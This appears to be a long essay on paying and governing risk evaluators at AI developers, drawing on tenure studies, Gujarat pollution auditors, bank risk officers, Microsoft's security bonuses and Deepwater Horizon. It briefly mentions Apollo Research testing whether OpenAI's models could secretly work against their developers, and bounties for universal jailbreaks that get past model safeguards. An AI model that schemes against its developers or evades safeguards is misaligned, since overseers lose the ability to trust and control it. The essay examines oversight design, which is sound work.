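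Economists published about 30% fewer papers a year within two years of getting tenure, and about 30% fewer highly cited ones, according to ArtsJournal's news item *Study*. They also published more papers that hardly anyone cited, according to a draft abstract of the research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does tenure encourage risk-taking?* (2016). This pattern looks more like reduced effort than greater risk-taking, which alone should have produced more highly cited papers as well as more that were rarely cited.

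There are two reasons not to judge tenured economists too harshly. Universities grant tenure to people who have just had several good years, and some of them were lucky, so their results would probably have declined even without tenure. Counting home runs may also miss the boldest work. An economist with ten ordinary projects, each with a 10% chance of a home run, can expect one. If the same economist spends those years on two very ambitious projects with a 10% chance each, the expected number falls to 0.2, although one success might change the field.

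*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) examined a much broader group of 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. In every discipline, they published increasingly often as the tenure decision approached. Afterwards, output fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology and chemistry.

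After tenure, about two-thirds of these academics took up at least one new topic, though almost all kept an old one. Their papers also drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, Tripodi and colleagues' measure of novelty, but a smaller share were among the most cited 5% in their field. This fits the idea that people with secure jobs take more risks in their research. However, novelty rose gradually rather than jumping at tenure, and Tripodi and colleagues stress that this correlation doesn't prove tenure caused the change.

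Manso's model may help explain the difference between disciplines. Tenure protects people who fail, but on its own it does little to reward later success. Biologists who run laboratories must win grants to pay their teams, so grant reviewers keep judging their work, whereas most economists can carry on without a large grant. The Howard Hughes scientists also had tenure or were on track for it, but they still faced a demanding second review. An AI developer that wants ambitious research would do better to copy that arrangement than to offer jobs for life.

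### Working for the next employer

A secure job doesn't remove every penalty for failure, because other people are watching too. Economists use the term career concerns for the things people do to influence what future employers believe about them. The standard model is Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), in which nobody knows how able a manager is and employers learn from results. After each result they update their estimate:

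new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − expected result).

Here k is the variance of ability divided by the sum of the variances of ability and luck. If ability and luck vary equally, k is one half, so a result worth $1 million more than expected raises the estimate of a manager's ability by $500,000. Managers early in their careers therefore work hard even without a bonus. As employers learn more about them, each new result changes the estimate less, so this incentive weakens.

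The same reasoning applies to the risks people choose. Suppose employers think a researcher is worth $1 million a year. A safe project would leave that estimate unchanged, while a risky one has even odds of raising it to $1.4 million or lowering it to $600,000. The average is $1 million either way, so a researcher who dislikes risk will choose the safe project. Manso cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would turn down a profitable project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast.

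Now suppose the employer guarantees the researcher's $1 million salary for several years. If the risky project succeeds, a rival will offer $1.4 million, and if it fails, the researcher still earns $1 million. The researcher's average pay rises to $1.2 million. A guaranteed job therefore works like a stock option whose exercise price is the current salary, and makes risky projects more attractive for the same reason.

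Job insecurity can also make people reckless. If a company will fire everyone whose estimated value is below $1 million, a researcher valued at $900,000 is certain to be dismissed after a safe project. A project with a 30% chance of a spectacular result is then the better choice for the researcher, even if it will probably waste the company's money. A team that expects to be shut down unless its next model beats a rival's could skip a month of tests for the same reason.

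### Bolder about what?

Job security could help a researcher at an AI developer spend three years on a safety idea that may lead nowhere, report that a nearly finished model has failed a test, or try a dangerous experiment that a more nervous colleague would avoid. All three take some courage, but the studies of funding, dismissal law and tenure measured only papers, citations, patents and lemonade-stand profits, which relate to the first kind of risk and not the other two.

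The release example illustrates how security can make people less careful. An employee with $1 million of stock, who would lose another $6 million in salary, reputation and peace of mind after a disaster, accepts at most a 2.8% chance of one. If $3 million of the $6 million is future salary and the company guarantees it whatever happens, the employee accepts up to 4.8%.

The same guarantee makes it cheaper to object. Suppose an employee who argues against a release has a one in five chance of losing that $3 million. Objecting then costs them $600,000 on average, and a guaranteed salary removes that cost. Which effect is stronger depends on how often objectors lose their jobs and whether the person with the guarantee is more likely to be stopping releases or approving them.

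Manso's model can't show whether job security makes people more willing to object. In the model, the employer always learns whether a project failed, so the worker never has to decide whether to report bad news, and a failure hurts nobody outside the company. Brogaard and colleagues mention that academic freedom matters for reasons other than highly cited papers, but their citation data can't show whether tenured economists criticise their universities more. To test this at an AI developer, a researcher would need records showing who objected to a release and whether people objected more often once their jobs were secure.

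Universities also rely on review committees, rather than professors' contracts, to prevent dangerous experiments. In the United States, even a tenured biologist normally needs a committee's permission to run a trial on patients or work with a dangerous virus. An AI developer could similarly guarantee several years' pay to people whose approved experiments fail or who report a problem, while keeping the right to fire anyone who runs a dangerous experiment without approval.

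## Paying the people who judge whether a model is safe

Risk evaluators at an AI developer often gain from a release because they hold the company's stock, whereas the university committees that approve dangerous experiments usually gain nothing if a project goes ahead. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that developers pay their risk evaluators in cash rather than stock.

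If a developer stops building and releasing models, its stock will probably fall, so an evaluator who holds that stock could lose much of their wealth by warning that a model is unsafe. Scholl thought this was a more basic problem than the technical questions people in the field debate, and a simple one to fix.

OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job with a salary of $555,000 plus equity. The advertisement didn't say how much equity, but OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million per employee would be worth nearly three times the salary. When Scholl wrote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also offered equity in their job listings for safety staff. None of the three seems to have since adopted a rule that evaluators be paid only in cash, although Anthropic has such a rule for the outside trustees who choose some of its directors.

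Cost is a weak objection to the proposal. If OpenAI had 50 risk evaluators and paid each of them $1.5 million a year in cash instead of stock, the total would be $75 million, just over 1% of the value of its stock pay in 2025. Deciding who counts as an evaluator would be harder, since engineers who run safety tests and executives who read the results also influence the judgment of whether a model is safe.

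### Warnings that cost the evaluator money

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had suggested a similar rule. He still favoured cash, but he set out the strongest objections he knew, including that a warning is more believable if it costs the evaluator money.

Suppose a developer considers 100 models over several years, and ten of them are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash loses little by warning that a model is dangerous and does so often, while one with a lot of the developer's stock does so only when nearly certain.

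| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator paid in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 10 dangerous models | 9 | 5 |
| Warnings about the 90 safe models | 18 | 2 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 33% | 71% |
| Share of approved models that are dangerous | 1.4% | 5.4% |

If executives act on every warning, they will release one dangerous model with the cash-paid evaluator and five with the stockholder. But if they act only on warnings that are more likely right than wrong, they will ignore the cash-paid evaluator and release all ten dangerous models. Greenblatt therefore thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators keeping quiet and how much from others ignoring them.

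One participant in the debate replied that a company has a broken process if it takes a risk estimate more seriously because the estimate hurt the person who made it. They said the company should decide in advance what to do at each level of risk. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect AI developers to work that well.

His other objection was about loyalty. Staff may accept a costly decision more readily from evaluators on the same contract as everyone else than from people they see as a rival camp. Greenblatt would find the case for paying evaluators in equity pretty good if they were all incorruptible, but he recommended cash because he doesn't think real companies can count on that.

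Both objections apply mainly inside the company, where an evaluator can truthfully say that a delay will lower the value of their own stock too. Outsiders can't easily tell which statements serve a developer's interests. Many already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they will probably put more trust in someone who owns no stock.

### Joe Carlsmith's equity

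Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about catastrophic risks from AI, joined Anthropic to work on the character of its model, Claude, and said he would accept equity. Scholl asked why he felt comfortable accepting it, since the job might one day require him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and said he didn't want it to make his decisions more dangerous for the world. But the sum was too large to refuse casually. He could give some of it away, and he also cared about his family, his security and his freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects. He planned to take the equity for now, reconsider as he learned more about his role, and try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its stock fall.

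He also worried about what would happen if safety staff felt pressure to refuse equity and received nothing in its place. A 2024 estimate put the pay of mid-level technical staff at the big developers at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Someone on $900,000 who turned down the equity would be left with about $300,000, while colleagues who made models more capable kept the full amount. Researchers who care about both safety and money would have a strong reason to avoid safety work. This is a good argument against voluntary pay cuts, but not against Scholl's proposal, which would replace the equity with cash.

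Another Anthropic employee, who had legally committed half of their equity to charity, doubted equity had much effect. They had never noticed it influencing them when they argued for something that would cost the company money. They thought friends, colleagues and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco biased people far more. A critic answered that people don't notice everything that affects their decisions. Scholl added that the evidence on AI risk is so ambiguous that even honourable people can talk themselves into a convenient conclusion.

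The Indian loan officers on commission, described earlier, inflated even the risk ratings that didn't affect their pay, which supports the critics' view. Social pressure may well be the larger bias, as the Anthropic employee believes, but a company can change a pay contract much more easily than it can change its employees' friendships.

Carlsmith's plan to reconsider later also has a weakness. If his role becomes more important, his equity may by then be worth several times as much, and he would already own it when deciding whether to keep it.

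### What a cash salary leaves in place

Paying employees in cash instead of stock removes only one of their reasons to keep quiet. In the earlier example, objecting to a release cost an employee an average of $600,000 in future salary. If the employee also owned $2 million of stock, and objecting would lower its price by 10%, they would lose another $200,000. Buying back the stock and paying them only in cash from then on would remove the $200,000 loss but leave the $600,000 one.

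Carlsmith similarly said that people without equity may still avoid annoying colleagues for fear of losing their salary. The executives who approve releases would also keep their stock, which is usually worth far more than an evaluator's.

A developer could go further and let someone else choose and pay its evaluators, or give up its power to dismiss them. Nobody has tested these changes at an AI developer, but economists and a state regulator in India tested both together on people who measure pollution.

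### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to its regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licence for dishonesty, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that false reports were common.

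Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although proper sampling at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors seem to have made up some readings. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell just below the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same factories, 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

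These auditors earned cash fees rather than stock, but their reports were unreliable because a factory that disliked an honest report could hire a different auditor next time.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditor's contract in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
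- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees whatever the report said.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

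The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal fell by about 80%, from 29% to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the factories with the new contract, so the drop didn't happen simply because the experiment attracted more honest people.

Six months after the last audits, factories audited under the new contract also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The clearest drop was in water pollution, and most of it came from the dirtiest factories. A few extreme readings account for part of the difference, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest factories cut pollution most because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. About 10% of the factories had had their water or electricity cut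 off as a penalty at least once in the year before the experiment, so factories had good reason to fear an honest report.

The economists introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe from the factory.

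AI developers could copy much of this. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign evaluators and pay them a fixed fee from it. A second team could repeat one in five tests, chosen at random, to check whether a model fails to write working malware or explain how to make a poison, as the first team reported. Rechecks are much less useful for judging the chance of a rare disaster, because the second team has no better way to measure it than the first. The fund would also achieve little unless someone could stop a release after a bad report, as Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity.

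### Risk officers at American banks

Most risk evaluators at AI developers are employees, so they resemble a bank's chief risk officer more than an outside auditor. Like a chief risk officer, they have to restrain colleagues who profit from taking risks.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, rated how much power risk managers had at 72 large American banks between 1994 and 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and if their pay, excluding stock and options, was high compared with the chief executive's. A bank also scored higher if its board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance, and if the committee met more often than those at other banks.

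On the worst 5% of trading days each year, the average bank's shares fell by 4.7%. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, this loss was about 13%, or roughly 0.6 percentage points, smaller the following year. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. Ellul and Yerramilli cite an earlier study by Keys and others, which found that fewer borrowers defaulted at mortgage lenders where risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

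Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from several statistical tests that this couldn't explain the whole pattern, but they acknowledge that it is very hard to rule out. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis didn't strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, so a bank's habits seem to last.

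The study also can't settle the argument over cash and equity, because it uses a risk officer's pay as a sign of rank and doesn't compare officers paid in cash with those paid in stock. Banks disclose pay only for their top five executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that lower-ranking risk officers earned just less than the fifth-highest-paid executive.

Creating the job isn't enough to reduce risk, according to a later study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). The Dodd-Frank Act required listed American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. The study compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. It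 found no sign that committees or risk officers reduced risk, and weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. It also cites other research that found banks used more derivatives after hiring a risk officer, perhaps because the appointment made executives feel they had already acted responsibly.

The two studies are compatible, because a bank can obey the law by appointing a risk officer and then ignoring that person's advice. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how senior and well paid the risk officer was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured mainly whether there was one. An AI developer that wants its head of preparedness to have influence should therefore give that person a high rank and high pay. The pay can be in cash, which would address part of Greenblatt's concern about evaluators becoming outsiders.

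The evidence for changing who chooses and pays evaluators, provided somebody also checks their work, is stronger than the evidence for changing the form of their pay. There is also some evidence for limiting who can dismiss evaluators, because the Gujarat factories lost that power over their auditors, but no study isolates the effect of that change. Paying evaluators in cash is still worthwhile, mainly because it is cheap and because the loan officers' behaviour suggests that incentives can distort judgements that seem honest.

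### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators work for other organisations but can see training and internal discussions that outsiders normally can't. The contracts vary a lot in who pays the evaluators and what they may publish.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture is therefore in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor before the experiment, paid by the company it assesses, but it also has other business to lose. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should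 have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has a more independent arrangement. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers desks, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk evaluators. Anthropic's conditions for real independence include owning no stock in the company and not depending on it for money, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

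METR is funded by donations and says it accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it had raised $71 million in six months by August 2026. The developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free in testing. Anthropic therefore can't cut METR's budget, but it could make the work impossible by withdrawing access. Some of METR's staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and those who might want to return have their own careers to think about. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

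Some outside evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR was at first the only evaluator at the top level. Anthropic has also discussed trials in which other nonprofits would use their own funds.

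OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi praised the choice of groups in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

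METR's rule against taking developers' money should cover its work at OpenAI too. It is unclear who pays the other three. Contract length matters as well as the source of the money. If OpenAI reads Apollo's reports and soon afterwards decides whether to invite it back, Apollo will have some reason to be lenient, as the Gujarat auditors did, even if a charity covers all its costs.

### Who can dismiss an evaluator

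Outside evaluators still depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

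Whoever is right about the reason, other employees may become less willing to help evaluators if they believe they could lose their jobs for it. Paying everyone in cash wouldn't remove that fear, nor would charitable funding for METR or Apollo.

The Dodd-Frank rules are a partial precedent, because they require a bank's chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive. An AI developer could go further and require a board committee to approve the dismissal of any risk evaluator, or of anyone accused of sharing too much with an outside evaluator. The committee would need to see the evidence, since some leaks endanger customers or reveal how to misuse a model. Its members should also hold no stock in the company, or they would have the same conflict of interest that Scholl wants to remove by paying evaluators in cash.

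## Microsoft's security bonuses and other pay for safety

Paying evaluators in cash removes one reason to overlook danger, and a company can also reward people for reducing it. Microsoft, which builds AI models and sells access to OpenAI's, has tied part of its executives' bonuses to cybersecurity since July 2024. Oil, mining and construction companies have tied pay to safety for much longer, and some of them improved their accident records while missing a much larger danger.

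### Two breaches and a new bonus

In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded the next year that Microsoft could have prevented the attack. It blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security spending and risk management. Quartz reported that Russian state-sponsored hackers attacked Microsoft's corporate email in January 2024. Microsoft later found evidence that they had used stolen information to access some of its source code and internal systems, but no evidence that they had reached the systems its customers use.

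Microsoft made security a separate category in its executives' bonuses for the fiscal year that began in July 2024. GeekWire describes the change as part of an effort to appease regulators and lawmakers.

Microsoft also changed how it reviews ordinary staff. In August 2024 Kathleen Hogan, then head of human resources, told employees that security would be a core priority for everyone, including people with no security role. Employees would have to discuss their contribution to security in performance reviews, and managers would consider it when deciding on promotions, raises and bonuses.

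### What the executives could earn

Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), sent to stockholders before their yearly meeting, describes the executive scheme. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had a target cash bonus of $7.5 million, three times his salary. Each part could pay more or less than its target, and the three non-financial categories could each score up to 200%.

| Part of Nadella's bonus, fiscal 2025 | Weight | Score | Payment |
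|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and operating income | 70% | 117% | $6.14 million |
| Security | 10% | 140% | $1.05 million |
| Product, customers and stakeholders | 10% | 160% | $1.20 million |
| Culture | 10% | 155% | $1.16 million |
| Total | 100% | 127.4% | $9.56 million |

If the directors had given Nadella zero for security, he would have lost $1.05 million, about 1% of his reported pay of $96.4 million that year.

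Most of Satya Nadella's pay came in stock, with a target of $50 million a year. Microsoft based these awards on revenue growth, with 35% of the weight on its cloud computing business, Azure, and then adjusted them for stockholders' returns over three years. Azure's revenue grew by 34.6% on the company's measure, slightly below the target of 36.8%, so that part paid 85.5% of its target. At this rate, before the adjustment for returns and any change in the share price, one more percentage point of Azure growth was worth about $1.2 million to Nadella, more than he received for a year of good work on security.

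The comparison leaves out that Nadella's stock also gives him some reason to care about security, because a breach that drove customers away would slow Azure's growth and lower the value of his shares. The stock gives him much less reason to care about a breach that mainly hurts the people whose emails the hackers read.

Security could count for more in the other top executives' bonuses than in Nadella's, because the three non-financial categories determined half of their bonuses and 30% of his. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that security would make up a third of the part based on individual performance, which is about 17% of the whole bonus. For Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, that is a target of roughly $417,000 a year, compared with a target of $19.5 million for her stock awards.

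Nadella's cash bonus has grown every year since the breaches.

| Fiscal year, ending in June | Cash bonus | Total reported pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $5.2 million | $79.1 million |
| 2025 | $9.56 million | $96.4 million |
| 2026 | $10.3 million | $90.6 million |

Nadella's 2024 bonus was low because he asked the board to cut it from about $10.7 million in recognition of the security failures. He gave up about five times what the security category paid him a year later. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* lists the stock portion of his 2026 pay as $77.5 million, using figures from the Seattle Times. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, repeats a report that weak Xbox revenue reduced his 2026 cash bonus. But that bonus was larger than the previous year's, and under the 2025 plan Xbox revenue directly affected the stock awards,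 so the reported reduction may have been to the stock awards instead.

### Who judged, and did security improve?

Microsoft's independent directors scored Nadella after hearing from senior executives and reading his self-assessment. The board's compensation committee, made up of some of the same directors, scored the other executives. The financial part of the bonus followed a formula, but the security part depended on the directors' judgement.

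When directors judge executives' performance instead of applying a formula, they can take account of attacks that a formula wouldn't have covered, and executives can't aim at a precise target. But directors can also be generous. Nadella scored well above 100% in all three categories they judged, and the other four top executives' average scores ranged from 140% to 157%.

To justify the 140% for security, Microsoft said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. It also cited measurable progress in all six areas of the programme, a new scheme for sharing intelligence with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. These are the company's own claims and most describe effort, so they are good evidence that Microsoft put more people to work on security but weak evidence that its products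 are now harder to hack.

In July 2025, a few weeks after the bonus year ended, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into about 400 organisations, including the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Microsoft's first repair had not fully fixed the flaws. The attack illustrates how hard it is to score security once a year, because work done one year may fail the next. A single attack doesn't prove that the programme failed, since some of the software was many years old and customers ran it on their own computers.

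Counting breaches wouldn't settle the question either. The number depends on how hard hackers try, and a company that gets better at detecting breaches will report more of them. Even if security did improve, pay may have had little to do with it, since government criticism and the risk of losing federal contracts gave Microsoft strong reasons to act anyway.

### Why one bonus can spoil another duty

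Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) set out the theory behind the multitasking problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, starting with an employee who has a single duty.

Suppose each unit of effort is worth $1 to the company. The company can't see effort, so it pays a salary plus a share b of a result it can see, which depends on effort and luck. Effort e is as unpleasant to the employee as losing ½ce² dollars, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last, and c measures how steeply this burden rises. The employee works until the burden of another unit equals the extra pay, b, which happens when e = b/c.

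A larger share produces more effort but also makes pay depend more on luck. An employee who dislikes risk will want a higher salary in return, and in the model this costs the company ½rb²σ², where r is the employee's risk aversion and σ² is the noise in the measure. The company and the employee together therefore gain

b/c − b²/(2c) − ½rb²σ².

This is largest when

bonus rate = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²).

If r·c·σ² is 1, the best bonus rate is 0.5, so the employee keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar. If it is 9, the best rate is 0.1. The best bonus is therefore smaller when the measure is noisier, which may be one reason Microsoft gave security a weight of only 10%.

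Now give the employee a second duty that nobody can measure, such as looking for hidden faults. Many people will do some of this without a bonus, because they take pride in their work or don't want anyone to get hurt. But time is limited. Suppose each extra unit of effort on the measured duty takes away k units from the unmeasured one, and a unit of unmeasured effort is worth v dollars. If the cost of effort rises equally steeply for both duties, the best bonus for the measured one becomes

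bonus rate = (1 − kv)/(1 + r·c·σ²(1 − k²)).

When k is zero, the two duties don't compete and this formula is the same as the first. Otherwise, each unit of measured effort gains the company $1 but loses it kv dollars' worth of unmeasured effort. If k is 0.5 and r·c·σ² is 1, the best rate is 0.29 when the two duties are equally valuable and 0.14 when a unit of unmeasured effort is worth $1.50. Once that unit is worth $2, the best rate is zero, so a flat salary is better than any bonus for measured work.

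For example, an engineer on a flat salary spends 30 hours a week on new features, worth $200 an hour to the company, and ten hours looking for faults, worth $800 an hour. The week's work is worth $14,000. If the company offers a bonus for features, the engineer might spend 44 hours on them and only two on faults. The week's work would then be worth $10,400, and the company would also owe the bonus.

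The opposite can happen when one duty makes the other easier. If simpler code is faster to write and also leaves fewer openings for hackers, k is negative and a bonus for speed also improves security. So before choosing a bonus, a company has to know whether the two kinds of work compete. Testing a model for another month clearly competes with releasing it quickly.

Under the model, a company could use two alternatives to a safety bonus. It could reduce the reward for the competing duty. For example, Microsoft's board could make security matter more to Nadella by giving Azure's growth less weight in his pay, without having to measure security any better. The company could also split the job, giving measurable work to one group on bonuses and unmeasurable work to another on flat salaries. The second option is a further reason to pay risk evaluators in cash, since a flat salary works only if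 they don't also hold stock that rewards quick releases.

Microsoft seems to be strengthening rewards instead. Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* reports that in November 2026 Azure's managers announced bigger stock awards for top performers and formal discussions with managers for employees who fall below expectations. The division's head wrote in a memo that staff must show "a meaningful step-change in impact." If managers judge impact mostly by growth, the bigger awards will work against the instruction to put security first.

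### Transocean's bonuses for 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. Transocean owned the rig and employed nine of the dead. A quarter of its executives' cash bonuses depended on safety. The following year, the company told stockholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its own measures.

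The company measured safety by its rate of recordable injuries and a score for how severe its incidents could have been. The formula alone would have paid the executives more than their target for safety. Because of the deaths, the board's compensation committee set the severity part to zero, which left the executives with about two-thirds of the target. After a public outcry, they gave their safety bonuses, more than $250,000 in total, to a fund for the victims' families.

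A disaster like this barely changes a company's injury rate. American companies usually count recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work. Suppose 20,000 employees each work 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 40 million hours. An explosion that kills 11 of them raises the yearly rate by 0.055. If the company also has 11 fewer sprained ankles and cut fingers that year, the rate doesn't change.

Managers can reduce everyday injuries with handrails, gloves and reminders to watch your step. Preventing a blowout takes different work, such as testing the cement in a well and stopping when a pressure reading looks wrong. Stopping an offshore rig can cost around a million dollars a day. On the day of the explosion, managers from Transocean and from BP, which had leased the rig, were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept someone off work.

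BP had received a warning about this five years earlier, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for evidence that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions.

These cases don't prove that safety bonuses caused either disaster. On the Deepwater Horizon, the pressure to save time and money probably mattered far more than the quarter of an executive's bonus that depended on safety. But the safety pay did nothing to offset that pressure, because executives could earn most of it without making a blowout any less likely.

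### Fewer injuries, or fewer reports?

Even for everyday injuries, a reward may reduce the number reported rather than the number that happen. Suppose a crew of 20 will share $10,000 if nobody reports an injury for three months. If one worker goes to the company doctor with a broken finger, everyone on the crew loses $500. Some workers will hide the injury, and some colleagues will encourage them to.

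The best-known evidence that rewards can improve safety comes from mining. *The Long-Term Effects of a Token Economy on Safety Performance in Open-Pit Mining* (Fox, Hopkins and Anger, 1987) covers two American mines that gave workers stamps to exchange for goods. Miners earned stamps when they and their group avoided injuries that kept someone off work, and when the company adopted their safety suggestions. They lost stamps for injuries, damaged equipment and failing to report an accident. Lost-time injuries and days off work fell a lot and stayed low for years, and the savings far exceeded the cost of the stamps.

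The mines introduced the stamps at different times, which makes coincidence less likely, but two mines are a small sample. Workers may still have hidden some injuries, though an injury that keeps someone at home for a month is harder to hide. The penalty for not reporting injuries also gave workers a reason to report them.

Construction companies fail to record a large share of their injuries whether or not they offer rewards. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors with medical claims from the same building project. Contractors whose workers thought the company cared little about safety left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% for contractors whose workers thought it cared more. A buyer who looked only at the logs could easily have picked the more dangerous contractor.

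Punishment seems to discourage people from reporting injuries more than rewards do. Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters for *Safety, incentives, and the reporting of work-related injuries among union carpenters*. Fewer than half said that people at their workplace reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined people who got hurt, but it had little connection with reward schemes. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012 and found only two studies that had tested whether rewards affect reporting. Neither found an effect, but several experts the office interviewed still believed that rewards for low injury rates discourage reporting.

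The common claim that bonuses for low injury rates merely hide injuries is plausible but not well established. There is better evidence that people keep quiet about injuries when they fear for their jobs. In *Are Recessions Good for Workplace Safety?*, Boone and van Ours (2006) examined why reported accidents fall when unemployment rises. Deaths at work, which are very hard to hide, don't follow the same pattern, so they concluded that workers report fewer injuries when losing a job would be more costly.

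### Safety pay at AI developers

Microsoft pays executives partly for progress in AI, but it has no separate score for preventing harm from AI models. In 2025, the product category of Nadella's bonus included 100 million monthly users of its Copilot assistants and new data centres for AI. His work on AI policy, including promoting responsible AI, appeared under culture, alongside recycling and clean water. Microsoft also credited Brad Smith with strengthening its responsible AI practices. An executive could therefore do badly on AI safety and still score well in all three categories.

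American law requires publicly traded companies to disclose their top executives' pay every year. Private developers don't have to, so outsiders know less about how their bonuses work. OpenAI will have to publish its executives' pay if it goes ahead with its stock market listing, and stockholders could then ask whether any of it depends on safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered outsiders money for finding faults in their models' safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, a single way of wording requests that would get past a model's safeguards on ten dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a similar discovery. People earn these rewards by revealing bad news, which is not true of an injury bonus.

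A developer could offer its own staff rewards for safety too, but each obvious measure has a weakness.

| What the developer rewards | How staff could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few incidents | Classify an incident as minor, or avoid looking for it | Let outsiders classify incidents, and penalise hiding one more than having one |
| Safety evaluations completed | Run many easy tests, or stop before a test finds anything | Let an independent team choose the tests |
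| Faults reported | Report one fault as ten, or leave a fault in place for a friend to find | Pay by severity, and exclude faults from a team's own recent work |

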